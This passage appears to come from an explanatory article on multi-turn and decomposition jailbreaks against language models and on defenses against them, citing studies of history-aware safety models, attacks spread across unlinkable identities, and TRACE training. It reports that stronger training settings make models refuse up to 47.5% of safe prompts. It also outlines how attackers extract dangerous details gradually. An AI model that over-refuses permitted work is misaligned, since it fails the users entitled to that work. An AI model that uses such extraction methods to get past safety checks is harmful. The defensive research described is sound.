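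Some experiments support giving defenses more of a user's history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a defense that tracked a user's earlier queries consistently beat one that checked each query alone, although attackers could make detection harder by mixing in harmless questions. Liao and colleagues built a tool that searches past questions for ones that may serve the same hidden goal, then passes them to a separate safety model. A Qwen safety model caught 52% of the harmful cases when given one related question and 74% when given five. With five, about 91% of its alarms were correct, almost the same share as with one.

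This approach works only if the provider can tell which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies against attackers who spread a task over identities that the provider couldn't connect. They allowed each policy to deny no more than 1% of legitimate requests for the same capabilities, and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or denied too many requests. The launch testers apparently didn't need to use multiple identities, since both firms published their attacks as single conversations.

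Stricter treatment of conversations can also make a model less useful. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method for training models to resist multi-turn attacks, with a setting that controls how strongly it penalizes unsafe behavior. With the weakest setting, 31.3% of attacks on a Llama 3.1 model succeeded, and the model refused 12.2% of safe prompts, up from 5.5% for the original model. With a rival method that had about the same refusal rate, 59.3% of attacks succeeded. The strongest setting reduced successful attacks only to 23.6%, but raised refusals of safe prompts to 47.5%.

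A limit like the one in the eight-detail example also requires someone to decide what to count. Glukhov and colleagues could calculate leakage because they knew which question the attacker wanted to answer. A provider has to guess the question, which is easier when the user has already asked for the weapon outright, as Tenable's tester did.

OpenAI could apply its own method to conversations without counting details. During training, the safety model could score everything the assistant has revealed so far, not just the new answer. A harmless-looking detail would then earn no reward if it completed a dangerous set. This would require long training conversations in which simulated users try to extract content gradually, and a safety model that could recognize when the details are dangerous in combination.

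### The missing experiment

Running the same adaptive multi-turn attacks on OpenAI's two matched models would settle the question, but no one appears to have published such a test as of December 2026. Outside researchers could train a smaller pair of their own, but they would have to reconstruct OpenAI's reward models and data.

The experiment would need two measures. Researchers could compare how often each model eventually gives a single answer that is unsafe on its own, which would test whether partial answers work as steps toward an unsafe one. They could also discard every answer that was unsafe on its own and ask a specialist whether the rest still amount to usable instructions, which would test whether partial answers work as pieces of an unsafe whole. An ordinary attack success rate covers only the first measure, because it typically depends on the worst single answer.

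A simpler test of whether the partial answers matter would need only one model. Researchers could take conversations in which GPT-5 gave a partial answer, replace that answer with a one-sentence refusal, and let the attacker continue. In Tenable's conversation, that would mean replacing GPT-5's offer to discuss history with a refusal and having the student ask about the Winter War anyway. If the attack succeeded just as often, the offer would have made little difference.
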